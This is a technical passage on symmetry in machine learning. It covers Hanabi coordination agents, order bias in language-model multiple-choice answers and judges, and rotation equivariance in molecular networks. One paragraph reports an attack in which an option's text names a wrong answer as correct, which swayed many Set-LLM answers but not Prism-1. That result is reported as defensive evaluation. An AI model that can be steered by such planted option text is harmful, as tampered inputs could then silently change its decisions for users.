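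To limit computation, Muglich and colleagues used two small groups of permutations. The first contains the five ways of shifting the colours along a fixed list. These rule out a code that depends on one particular colour, because shifts can turn any colour into any other. But they still allow an agent to answer each colour hint with a hint of the next colour on the list. The second group adds five permutations that reverse the list, which rule out this convention too because they turn the next colour into the previous one. The agents trained with Other-Play restricted to one of these groups, and the averaging began only when they played with new partners.

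| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play | Games that lost every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play, 120 permutations | 23.93 ± 0.02 | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 30.8% |
| Equivariant, 5 permutations | 23.96 ± 0.03 | 15.45 ± 0.47 | 24.3% |
| Equivariant, 10 permutations | 23.95 ± 0.03 | 16.08 ± 0.42 | 19.7% |

Muglich and colleagues conclude that both equivariant versions outperform Other-Play, but the cross-play scores are too uncertain to establish this. The version with ten permutations leads by 0.76 points, but the error bars, which are standard errors, imply a standard error of about 0.77 for that difference. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The other version's lead of 0.13 points is negligible.

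The true uncertainty is probably larger than these error bars, because every agent plays with every other agent in its group, so one unusual agent affects many of the scores. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that this common practice violates the independence that valid confidence intervals require. The comparison may also favour the equivariant agents, because they all had one simple architecture, while the Other-Play agents were the original 12, which had four different architectures. In the original experiment, the Other-Play agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another.

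The difference in how often agents lost every point looks more substantial, though it has no error bars. Since those games count as zero, the table implies average scores in the remaining games of 22.1 for Other-Play and 20.4 and 20.0 for the equivariant versions. The equivariant agents lost every point less often but scored about two points less in the other games.

A fairer test is to symmetrize existing agents and compare their scores before and after. Averaging over ten permutations raised the Other-Play agents' cross-play score from 15.32 to 16.48. It raised the score of agents trained with independent Q-learning, a standard method without any symmetry, from 10.53 to 13.62. Muglich and colleagues report that both gains are statistically significant. Averaging would leave an exactly equivariant network unchanged, so the Other-Play agents' gain suggests that they had learned the symmetry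 only approximately.

The self-play agents that had scored 2.52 improved only to 3.61. If a network acts very differently under each recolouring, averaging its choices produces nearly random play.

### Conventions that survive recolouring

Even the symmetrized agents score about eight points less with strangers than in self-play. One reason is that a private code can be symmetric. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Recolouring the cards doesn't change this code, so enforcing colour symmetry can't remove it.

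Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that this problem can arise even with perfect training. Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. Symmetric agents have to start at random. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan gets them a second point. Two agents with the same plan average 0.5, which is the best Other-Play can achieve. But an agent that repeats, paired with one that switches, averages −0.5.

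Treutlein and colleagues suggest that Other-Play's gap in Hanabi may have the same cause. Designers could close the gap by agreeing on a rule that ranks the tied strategies, and this is provably optimal under the paper's formal definition of the problem. However, an arbitrary ranking is itself a convention that the designers must arrange beforehand, so Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the formal definition fails to capture the aim of zero-shot coordination.

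Another approach is to look for more symmetries. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) consider transformations that turn strategies that are optimal in self-play into other optimal strategies, even if the transformations don't preserve the game's rules. These can connect strategies that differ in more than the names of the colours. The designer doesn't have to supply the transformations. Each agent trains six strategies by self-play, searches for relabellings of observations and actions that preserve the strategies' scores, and keeps the best 11.

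Other-Play with these 11 transformations reached a cross-play score of 21.64, compared with 8.61 for all 120 colour permutations and 4.02 for self-play alone. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 15.32 because the basic training algorithm was not the one from 2020. In Overcooked V2, a cooking game, the learned symmetries raised cross-play from 6.7 to 15.8 but lowered self-play from 162 to 28, so the gap between the two nearly closed mostly because the agents had become bad at the game. The method also fails in a two-lever game like the one above, where no relabelling turns the agents that repeat into those that switch.

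### Symmetry from randomness

The best cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi now come from agents that have no built-in symmetry and were not told that the colours are interchangeable. Many training methods give agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random, so that they explore. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 and had the trained agents always take their most probable action. Cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, just above the previous record of 24.30, while self-play scores barely changed.

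Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealized form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same strategy, wherever the run starts. That strategy must be symmetric, because otherwise recolouring it would give a second possible end point. In practice, a partner who keeps making random moves presumably makes a private code less useful, so it is harder for training to settle on one.

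But the same randomness can prevent useful cooperation. In one example, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob wins 10 points for naming the animal correctly and loses 10 for naming the wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up 8 points to show Bob the animal, or quit and gain 1 point. Without a prior agreement, Bob can't learn anything from the light, so the best symmetric plan is to show him the animal, for a net gain of 2 points. But with enough randomness to prevent private light codes, Bob answers too unreliably for this to be worthwhile, and Alice learns to quit.

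A similar problem appeared in the card game Yokai, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that in Overcooked V2, cross-play caught up only after self-play had become much worse.

### Partners who already have conventions

People often have conventions, so an agent that has learned to avoid them may be a poor partner. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*. For example, a driver with no preference between left and right is at a disadvantage where everyone else drives on the left.

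They respond by applying the symmetry to the partners. The agent trains with teammates that use conventions, but sees each one through random recolourings. A teammate's conventions then appear in up to 120 versions, and the agent has to work out from the teammate's moves which version it is seeing. This is compatible with equivariance, which stops an agent from favouring a colour in advance but still lets it respond to a partner that does.

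For agents trained with six self-play teammates, recolouring raised the average score with unfamiliar teammates of the same kind from 13.09 to 15.40 (standard errors 0.49). The agents also learned to give fewer colour hints, because these were likely to trigger an unexpected reaction. That made them worse partners for agents trained by off-belief learning, which rely on the literal information in colour hints. Off-belief learning teaches agents to interpret each move as if all earlier moves had been random.

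In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues show how large the problem is. They paired Hanabi agents with bots trained on human games, and with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players. They also asked language models to write Hanabi-playing programs, with and without a description of these conventions.

| Agent | With separately produced agents of its kind | With bots trained on human games | With the convention-following bot |
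|---|---|---|---|
| Large randomness bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using programs by GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The agents with a large randomness bonus cooperate almost perfectly with one another but very badly with the convention-following bot, so cross-play between training runs is also a proxy. Wolski and colleagues found that, at least in Yokai, cross-play between runs predicts quite well how Other-Play agents do with partners from a different implementation of Other-Play. The averages were 4.89 within implementations and 4.85 across them. But those partners all learned by the same method, and none brought conventions from elsewhere.

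The hybrid in the last row is a neural network trained by self-play with the large randomness bonus and a penalty for departing from the program's moves. The bonus discourages private conventions, and the program supplies public ones. The hybrid scores higher with the convention-following bot than the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05).

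## Language models that cannot see the order of options

The order of options in a multiple-choice question is usually as arbitrary as the colours in Hanabi. The group here consists of all permutations of the options, and the text of the option a language model chooses should be invariant under them, even though its letter may change.

Language models often break this symmetry. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Khan and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, after rounding its weights to four bits to save memory. They asked it which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, using four orders that put each option in every position. The model answered A every time, so it chose the flashlights only when they came first. Before the rounding, it chose the flashlights in all four orders, but it still changed its answer to 77 percent of 1,200 questions under at least one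 of eight orders.

### Position as a proxy

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested ten decision models, which return a probability for each option in one pass without writing text. Other software uses such models to route documents or choose an agent's next tool, often with no human check. On a set of hard knowledge questions, the models lost between 13.5 and 64.2 percent of their average accuracy when an answer counted only if it was right in every order tried. Size helped only a little, as a model with 27 billion weights lost about 3 points less than one with 2.2 billion.

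Accuracy losses were larger with longer lists. OpenAI's decision model lost 2.2 percent of its average accuracy with 4 options and 55.8 percent with 151. Part of this increase comes from the test, because Liu and colleagues tried as many orders as there were options, so a longer list gave the model more chances to fail.

The same problem affects judges, which are language models that compare other models' outputs. A judge that prefers whichever response comes first is using position as a proxy for quality. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts an average of 31.4 percent of the time when the two responses were swapped. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent. The model chose whichever response came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent in 142 comparisons and favoured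 the second response much less strongly.

A judge's average preference for one position can greatly understate how often the order of the responses changes its verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far a judge's rate of choosing one position differs from one half, and finds values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge that favoured the first response as often as the second would score zero, even if swapping the responses changed its verdict in many cases.

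A network can learn to favour a position if the right answers in its training data tend to appear there. Khan and L (2026) point out in *Maya a1* that the standard training script for Laya, a decision model, keeps every list in its original order, which allows this. But Liu and colleagues spread the right answers evenly over all positions before training, and their model still lost 10.4 points of accuracy in the worst order. Correcting for the model's average preference for each position didn't help, which suggests that the effect of position varied from question to question. Balancing the data stops position from being a useful proxy, but it doesn't make the network ignore position.

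### How Set-LLM removes the order

A transformer can get the order of its input from two sources. One is the position number given to each token (a word or piece of a word), which enters the attention calculation. The other, used in most language models, is a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. With neither, attention would treat the text as an unordered collection, because it computes weighted sums, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Removing only the position numbers doesn't hide the order, because under a causal mask the first token can draw on one token, the second on two and so on, and the model can reconstruct the order from this.

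Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, therefore change both. Take a prompt that asks which thing is edible and offers a green apple, an old shoe and a brick. If each word or colon is one token, the position numbers are:

| Token | Ordinary number | Set-LLM number |
|---|---|---|
| Which | 0 | 0 |
| is | 1 | 1 |
| edible | 2 | 2 |
| : | 3 | 3 |
| green | 4 | 4 |
| apple | 5 | 5 |
| old | 6 | 4 |
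| shoe | 7 | 5 |
| brick | 8 | 4 |
| Answer | 9 | 9 |
| : | 10 | 10 |

Every option starts at 4, so the numbers encode the order of "green" and "apple" but not the order of the apple and the shoe. After the options, the count resumes at 9 because the options contain five tokens in total, whatever their order.

Set-LLM also replaces the causal mask. The tokens of the prompt may draw on one another in both directions, except that tokens in different options may not:

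| Tokens in | May draw on the question and "Answer:" | May draw on their own option | May draw on other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| green apple | Yes | Yes | No |
| old shoe | Yes | Yes | No |
| brick | Yes | Yes | No |

The mask's exception keeps the words of each option together by letting them attend to each other directly. Without it, the model could not tell "green apple" and "old shoe" from "old apple" and "green shoe", because both pairs have the same words at the same position numbers.

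Egressy and Stühmer tested the changes one at a time on Gemma 2B, a small language model, and trained each version. The table gives accuracy in percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Worst-order accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order of the options.

| Position numbers | Mask | Average order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
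| Ordinary | Causal | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| None | Causal | 35.7 | 14.8 |
| None | All prompt tokens connected | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Shared between options | All prompt tokens connected | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Shared between options | Options separated | 57.8 | 57.8 |

The second row confirms that the causal mask alone is enough to convey word order. In the third row, the order of the options has no effect, but neither does the order of any other words, and accuracy is low. The complete design is slightly more accurate than the ordinary model on average and far more accurate in the worst order. After some extra training for all models, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model even on the average order in 18 of the 20 combinations of five language models and four benchmarks.

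The invariance is exact in theory, but computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Egressy and Stühmer had to run their models with 32-bit numbers to eliminate these differences, which makes the models slower.

### Luce's choice axiom and separate scores

Set-LLM stops options from attending to each other directly, but they still affect each other through the question. The question's tokens attend to every option in one layer, and each option attends to the question in the next. This treats all the options alike, so it doesn't reveal their order, but adding a bicycle to the list could change how the network rates the apple against the shoe.

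*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to rule this out too by requiring Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. The axiom states that the ratio between two options' probabilities must be the same whatever other options are available. If the apple is four times as likely as the shoe when they are the only options, it must remain four times as likely after someone adds the bicycle.

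Luce proved that this forces each option to have a fixed score of its own. Pick any option $r$ as a reference, and let $v(a)$ be the ratio of $a$'s probability to $r$'s when only those two are available. In the set $\{a, b, r\}$, the axiom fixes the ratio of $a$ to $r$ at $v(a)$ and that of $b$ to $r$ at $v(b)$, so the ratio of $a$ to $b$ is $v(a)/v(b)$. The axiom carries this ratio over to every other set that contains them. The probabilities must add up to 1, so in any set $S$

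$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} v(b)}.$$

The score $v(a)$ does not depend on the other members of $S$. If the order of the list doesn't matter either, $v(a)$ depends only on the question and the option. A transformer is guaranteed to have this form only if it computes each score from the question and that option alone. Otherwise, it satisfies the axiom only if training happens to make it ignore the other inputs.

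The choice axiom requires scoring each option separately, but order symmetry alone does not. The design in *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) compares the options with one another in a final stage that contains no position numbers, and it is still invariant to their order by construction.

Prism-1 puts each option in its own block after the shared question. All the blocks start at the same position number, and each token can draw only on the question and on earlier tokens in its own block. At the end of each block, the model gives the probabilities that "yes" and "no" answer whether the option is correct. The option's score is $\log(P(\text{yes})/P(\text{no}))$. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the sum of the results.

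Suppose the odds of "yes" to "no" are 4 for the apple, 1 for the shoe and 0.25 for the brick. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. Adding a bicycle with odds of 1 lowers these to 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, but the apple is still four times as likely as the shoe. The bicycle could become the top choice only if its own score were the highest.

If someone can tamper with the list of options, it matters whether one option's text can affect another option's score. Teng and colleagues added an option whose text named one of the wrong options as the correct answer. This moved 23 percent of answers to the named option in a Set-LLM network built on Gemma 4 12B, and 15 percent in one built on Qwen3-8B. It moved none in Prism-1, because an option's text cannot affect another option's score there. Text planted in the question would still affect every score in Prism-1.

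### Building the symmetry in or training for it

Teng and colleagues compared Prism-1 with the usual method, which lists the options under letters and reads off the probability of each letter. They trained both on the same 9,100 questions, randomly shuffling each question's options for the letter method. The five test sets had between 2 and 20 options per question.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
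| Answers changed by one shuffle, letters before training | 20.0% | 11.9% |
| Answers changed by one shuffle, letters after training | 7.4% | 7.1% |
| Answers changed by one shuffle, Prism-1 | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy, letters after training | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy, Prism-1 | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| Right both before and after the shuffle, letters after training | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| Right both before and after the shuffle, Prism-1 | 78.0% | 79.5% |

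Making the network ignore the order of the options changed its accuracy on the original order so little that the differences could be due to chance. But it made correct answers stay correct when the options were reordered.

More training on shuffled lists did not make the network's answers independent of order. After three passes through the data, one shuffle still changed about 6 percent of them. This is unsurprising, since each pass includes only one of the many possible orders for each question. The training loss also only weakly penalizes a dependence on order that rarely causes a wrong answer.

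Sorting the options alphabetically makes every shuffle produce the same list, but the network still depends on position, which the alphabet now determines. When Teng and colleagues sorted from Z to A instead of A to Z, 7.2 percent of the answers changed for one model and 8.5 percent for the other. Sorting also fails when the list grows, because a new option moves the ones after it further down.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison on a model with 1.7 billion weights, averaging over seven datasets. Their version of separate blocks, called tree attention, ends with a token that draws on all the options, so it has the order symmetry but doesn't guarantee the choice axiom.

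| Method | Average accuracy | Points lost in the worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one pass | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| Four passes, same order each time | 67.1% | 14.2 |
| Four passes, new order each time | 67.7% | 9.5 |
| Averaging the answers over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 |
| Encoding the options without the question | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention | 67.9% | 0 |

Repeating the data in a fixed order raised the loss to 14.2 points, and shuffling removed a third of that. A comparison with ordinary training unfairly makes shuffling look almost useless. Averaging over orders, a partial symmetrization, worked better than shuffling but took eight runs per question.

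Separating the options from one another did not reduce accuracy here, but separating them from the question reduced it by more than seven points. The drop was especially large on questions such as which of several things is *not* a mammal, where accuracy fell from 68.0 to 44.4 percent.

Khan and L found the same pattern in Laya. Their test is stricter than a single shuffle because it counts any change in the answer across three to six orders. Laya changed its answer to 25.8 percent of the questions. Training on new data reduced this to 11.4 percent, shuffling the same data to 7.2 percent, and separate blocks to 0.5 percent. Accuracy was 86.3 percent with shuffling alone and 86.0 percent with separate blocks. The benefit of shuffling itself is less certain than these figures suggest, because repeated training runs varied by a few points.

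They also gave the models twelve options with identical descriptions, which differed only in position and a randomly assigned letter. The original Laya gave the most probable position 4.9 times the probability of the least probable one. After shuffled training the ratio was still 2.2, compared with 1.2 for separate blocks. Shuffling had mostly taught the network to let content override position when the content was informative. Tests that used only clear questions would miss the remaining position bias, which could determine the answer in close cases.

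### Options that depend on one another

Order symmetry is wrong for some questions, just as rotational symmetry is wrong for telling a 6 from a 9. "None of the above" means something different at the top of the list, and "both A and B" changes meaning whenever A or B moves. If a designer can identify such options in advance, one remedy is to leave them in place and require symmetry only among the others.

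*RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for lists that mix both kinds of question. RoToR itself needs no training and lets the options draw on one another. It sorts the options alphabetically and joins the ends of the list into a circle. For each option, it numbers the positions around the circle so that this option comes last. With an apple, a brick and a shoe, the order is brick, shoe, apple for the apple, and shoe, apple, brick for the brick. The circle is the same whatever order the options were listed in, but alphabetical order still influences the answer, as it does with ordinary sorting.

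To handle questions where order matters, Yoon and colleagues run both the ordinary model and RoToR, add 0.2 to the probability of the ordinary model's answer, and use whichever answer then has the higher value. They tested this method with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

| | Accuracy in the original order | Accuracy in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 68.3% | 64.8% |
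| RoToR | 63.2% | 62.6% |
| RoToR with routing | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Routing recovers the accuracy that RoToR loses, but it also brings back nearly all of the ordinary model's drop when the options are reversed. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since reversing the options breaks questions with "none of the above". Still, the model's confidence seems to predict poorly whether order matters. A router that picked the right answer whenever either model had it would reach 75.0 percent accuracy in the original order.

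Prism-1 also has difficulty with "none of these" and with questions that ask for the odd one out, because it scores each option separately and these answers depend on the other options. The order of the options is still irrelevant, so a network with order symmetry can answer such questions if its options interact. Teng and colleagues found little benefit from adding a stage that compared all the options. On their five test sets, it raised accuracy by 0.9 points on one model and 0.7 on the other, which is within the variation between training runs. But those sets mostly contain questions whose options can be judged one at a time.

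The choice axiom itself gives implausible probabilities when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. The axiom gives each of the three a probability of one third, so the chance of taking the car falls from a half to a third. A traveller who doesn't care about bus colour should still take the car half the time.

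In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) tested this on a small model that scores options separately. When they added five paraphrases of one wrong option to each question, the model's accuracy fell from 96 to 57 percent. They attribute the drop to the right answer losing probability to the duplicates, but that can't be the whole explanation. Exact copies would get the same score as the original, so a right answer that beat the original would still come first. The model's choice changes only if a paraphrase scores higher than the right answer, and each added paraphrase is another chance for that to happen.

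To correct this, they estimate how many options resemble each one and subtract the logarithm of that number from its score. With six near-copies, each copy's score falls by up to $\log 6$, or about 1.8. Accuracy recovered to 74 percent. The correction deliberately gives up the choice axiom, because an option's final score now depends on the other options, but the order of the list still has no effect. A designer can also merge duplicates before the model scores them.

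### Reward models and judges

A standard reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, reads the prompt and one response at a time. If two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person would prefer the first is

$$P(1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}.$$

This is the formula that Luce's axiom requires for two options. If two responses have scores of 3 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.88 in either order. Such a reward model can't have an order bias, even without being trained to avoid one, because it never receives the order of the responses.

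A judge that reads both responses in one prompt is not guaranteed to ignore their order, because the tokens of the later response can draw on the earlier one but not the reverse. A pair has only two orders, so the developer can run the judge on both and average the probabilities it gives each response. This makes the result exactly symmetric but doubles the computation. Longer lists have many more orders, so it is more practical to put the options in separate blocks or score each one separately.

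Neither change stops a judge or a reward model from preferring long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found that the cheap ones strongly preferred longer, more elaborate responses, but the most capable ones showed no such preference. Length, a confident tone and neat formatting all stay with a response when it moves from first place to second, so swapping can't separate them from quality. In the experiment by Khan and L, even the model with separate blocks preferred some option names to others, because each name moved with its option.

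To remove a preference for length, the designer needs a transformation that changes the length of a response without changing its quality. Padding the response with empty sentences makes it worse, and cutting it may remove something useful. A program can reorder a list exactly, but changing only the length of an answer requires judging what makes the answer good.

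## Rotation in molecules and turbulent flow, built in or learned from data

A program can rotate a molecule as exactly as it can reorder a list. A data file describes a molecule by each atom's element and three coordinates, and the coordinates depend on which way the axes point. The molecule's energy is the same in every orientation, so a network that predicts energy should be invariant to rotation. The forces on its atoms rotate with the molecule, so a network that predicts forces should be equivariant.

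Orientation can still act as a proxy, because a person or a program chose the axes. Suppose one laboratory measured mostly soluble compounds and its software aligned the longest side of each molecule with the x-axis, while another measured mostly insoluble compounds and stored them at random angles. A network trained on both sets of files could predict solubility partly from how far a molecule extends along x, but this would fail on files from other sources. Lawrence and colleagues proposed a test that uses a classifier to distinguish original examples from rotated copies, which would detect the first laboratory's alignment.

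For molecules and turbulent flow, the designer knows that rotation changes the proxy but not the intended feature. Researchers disagree about whether to build the symmetry into the network or train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data.

A network with built-in symmetry doesn't have to learn that orientation is irrelevant, and it can't use orientation as a proxy, regardless of how the data files were made. But its layers need special operations to combine arrows and more complicated quantities while keeping track of how each one turns. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, note that such networks can be 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, partly because programmers have done less to optimize them. They propose that designers weigh the accuracy an ordinary network loses through its imperfect symmetry against the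 equivariant network's slower speed and more difficult training.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has used both approaches. AlphaFold 2 (2021) built rotational symmetry into the component that positions the parts of the protein. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced that component with an ordinary network trained on randomly rotated copies. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaFold 3 as a prominent case in which the developers saw no benefit from an equivariant architecture. But AlphaFold 3 also generates structures by a different method and covers many more kinds of molecule, so its success doesn't show the effect of removing the built-in symmetry alone.

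### Splitting the loss in two

To find out how well an ordinary network has learned the symmetry, one can rotate a molecule, run the network, and rotate the output back. An exactly equivariant network gives the same answer every time. The answers of any other network scatter around their average, which is also the output that symmetrization would give. Let $z_g = g^{-1}f(gx)$ be the answer for rotation $g$, $\mu$ the average answer and $y$ the correct one. Shen and colleagues show that the squared error then splits exactly into two parts, much as it did for Elesedy and Zaidi:

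$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\|z_g - y\|^2 \;=\; \|\mu - y\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_g\,\|z_g - \mu\|^2.$$

The loss is the sum of the symmetrized network's error and the equivariance error. Suppose the correct force on an atom is 1.5 and the network predicts 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 for four orientations. The average prediction is 1.0, so the symmetrized network's squared error is 0.25. The equivariance error is the variance of the predictions, 0.02. The total loss is 0.27, and imperfect symmetry accounts for about 7 percent of it.

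Shen and colleagues tracked this percentage on held-out molecules while training three networks. It fell to 2 percent or less in all three within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which took minutes.

| Network | Task | Share of loss after the early drop | Share later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | Predicting forces in small molecules | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Proteína | Generating protein backbones | At most 2% | 0.04% to about 6%, depending on the stage of generation |
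| VoxMol | Removing noise from molecules drawn on a grid | About 2% | 5–10% after 50,000 steps |

Proteína starts from random noise and gradually moves the atoms into place. Its share is close to zero at the start and about 6 percent when the protein is nine tenths finished.

Networks learn the symmetry quickly because it is a much better conditioned problem than the main task. A loss curves steeply in some directions of the weights and gently in others, and its condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. When this ratio is large, gradient descent must take small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep directions, so it progresses slowly in the gentle ones. For EScAIP, the condition number was about a billion for the symmetric part of the loss and about a million for the equivariance error. The two differed in the same direction by a factor of roughly 100 for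 Proteína and 10 for VoxMol. These measurements cover only a subset of each network's weights, early in training, but they fit the observed order of learning.

Networks also don't need many molecules to learn rotational symmetry. Proteína's early drop in equivariance error came after about the same number of steps whether it trained on all 225,000 proteins or on a thousandth of them. That was 4 percent of the way through the first pass over the full set, and around the 53rd pass over the small one. The network needed training on new rotations. But EScAIP's equivariance error crept up again later in training when it had only 500 or 5,000 examples.

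These results are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, EScAIP is nearly equivariant by design, because all its internal features are invariant to rotation. Only its last layer can break the symmetry, by using different weights for the x, y and z components of the force, so it only has to learn to make those three sets of weights agree. Second, the equivariance error can be a small share of the loss just because the rest of the loss is large. For VoxMol, that share went back up because its predictions kept improving while its equivariance error levelled off.

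Even when asymmetry accounts for only a small share of a network's loss, the network may not behave symmetrically in use. In *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025) used VoxMol to generate variants of a known molecule, with and without rotating it first. Even small versions of the network removed noise almost equivariantly. But rotating the starting molecule lowered the share of stable variants by 1 percentage point for the full network, 3 for a quarter-sized one and 4 for the smallest. For a full-sized network trained without rotated copies, the drop was 5 points. The scores have spreads of roughly 20 to 30 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but their direction is what one would expect if small asymmetries add up over many steps.

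VoxMol may also have learned the symmetry inefficiently. Shen and colleagues compared its internal representations of molecules on a similarity scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. Two rotations of the same molecule scored 0.64, hardly more than the 0.58 for two different molecules. The network apparently learned to handle each orientation separately. Nowara and colleagues suggest that this is why VoxMol needs its 111 million weights. Their equivariant comparison network had only half a million, but a pass through the data still took 90 minutes, compared with two hours for VoxMol.

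### Does the advantage disappear with scale?

In 2024, Brehmer and colleagues tested whether built-in symmetry matters only when data are scarce, as many researchers expected. They compared an ordinary transformer with one equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections at predicting the motion of three to ten colliding objects. Gravity would have broken the symmetry, so the networks received its direction as an input that rotated with the scene.

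With a fixed amount of computation, the equivariant transformer needed fewer distinct examples than the ordinary one. Training the ordinary transformer on transformed copies closed this gap if it made enough passes through the data. But with practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had lower error at every amount of computation tested across a thousandfold range, by a similar factor each time. The remaining advantage was therefore in computation, the opposite of what the usual argument predicts.

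However, the measure of computation used by Brehmer and colleagues favours the equivariant network. They counted the arithmetic operations needed in theory, but two networks with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant one used the hardware particularly inefficiently. A designer who pays for computing by the hour might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same experiments.

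Even the claim about scarce data has exceptions. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025) give each atom its own set of axes, which turn with the molecule, and describe the atom's surroundings relative to them. An ordinary network can then process these descriptions and remain exactly equivariant. Their network ran four to five times faster than Equiformer, a widely used equivariant network, but was less accurate on most of the properties compared. When they replaced the local axes with data augmentation, the augmented network had a lower error than the equivariant one with few training examples, though the equivariant network's error fell faster as data increased. Gerhartz and colleagues note that this contradicts the common belief about scarce data, and that earlier work with a different architecture and dataset had found the same.

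### Which symmetries a network can learn

By 2026, the strongest test of learning rotational symmetry from data came from interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a collection of atoms and the forces on them. They replace quantum-mechanical calculations that can take thousands of times longer. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) scaled up one such network, PET, which learns rotation and reflection symmetry entirely from rotated and reflected copies of its training examples.

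PET still has other symmetries built in. Reordering the atoms in the file, or moving them all by the same distance in the same direction, doesn't change its output. Bigi and colleagues explain the difference by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to see to cover each symmetry. They assume that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (a hundred-billionth of a metre).

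| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion, which turns a structure into its mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation, with neighbours up to 4 ångströms away | About 20,000 |
| Translation, in a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | About 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | $30!$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ |

The figure for rotation, the area of a sphere of radius 4 divided into squares of side 0.1, is too low because it only counts the places where one distant atom can go. The other atoms can still turn around the line to that atom, which raises the number to about 5 million. That is a lot of copies, but large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, and a smooth network doesn't need an example of every one. No dataset could cover a meaningful fraction of $30!$ copies.

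Building in the order symmetry also requires almost nothing extra, since transformers for sets ignore position numbers, as Shen and colleagues observe. There is little debate about building it in, because it is hopeless to learn from data. Rotation is controversial because it is demanding to build in and fairly easy to learn.

### Learned and built-in rotation in 2026

Bigi and colleagues compared PET with the best openly available equivariant models on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that tests how well models predict which of about 250,000 hypothetical crystals would be stable. It also measures errors in the models' predictions of crystal structure and thermal conductivity.

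| Model | Rotation | Stability score (higher is better) | Heat conduction error | Structure error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | Learned | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| eSEN | Built in | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| NequIP | Built in | 0.906 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

PET matches or beats the other models on nearly every measure. On a separate collection of molecules, it predicted energies more accurately than eSEN in all seven categories and forces in five of them. These results show that a network can reach the top level of accuracy without built-in rotational symmetry.

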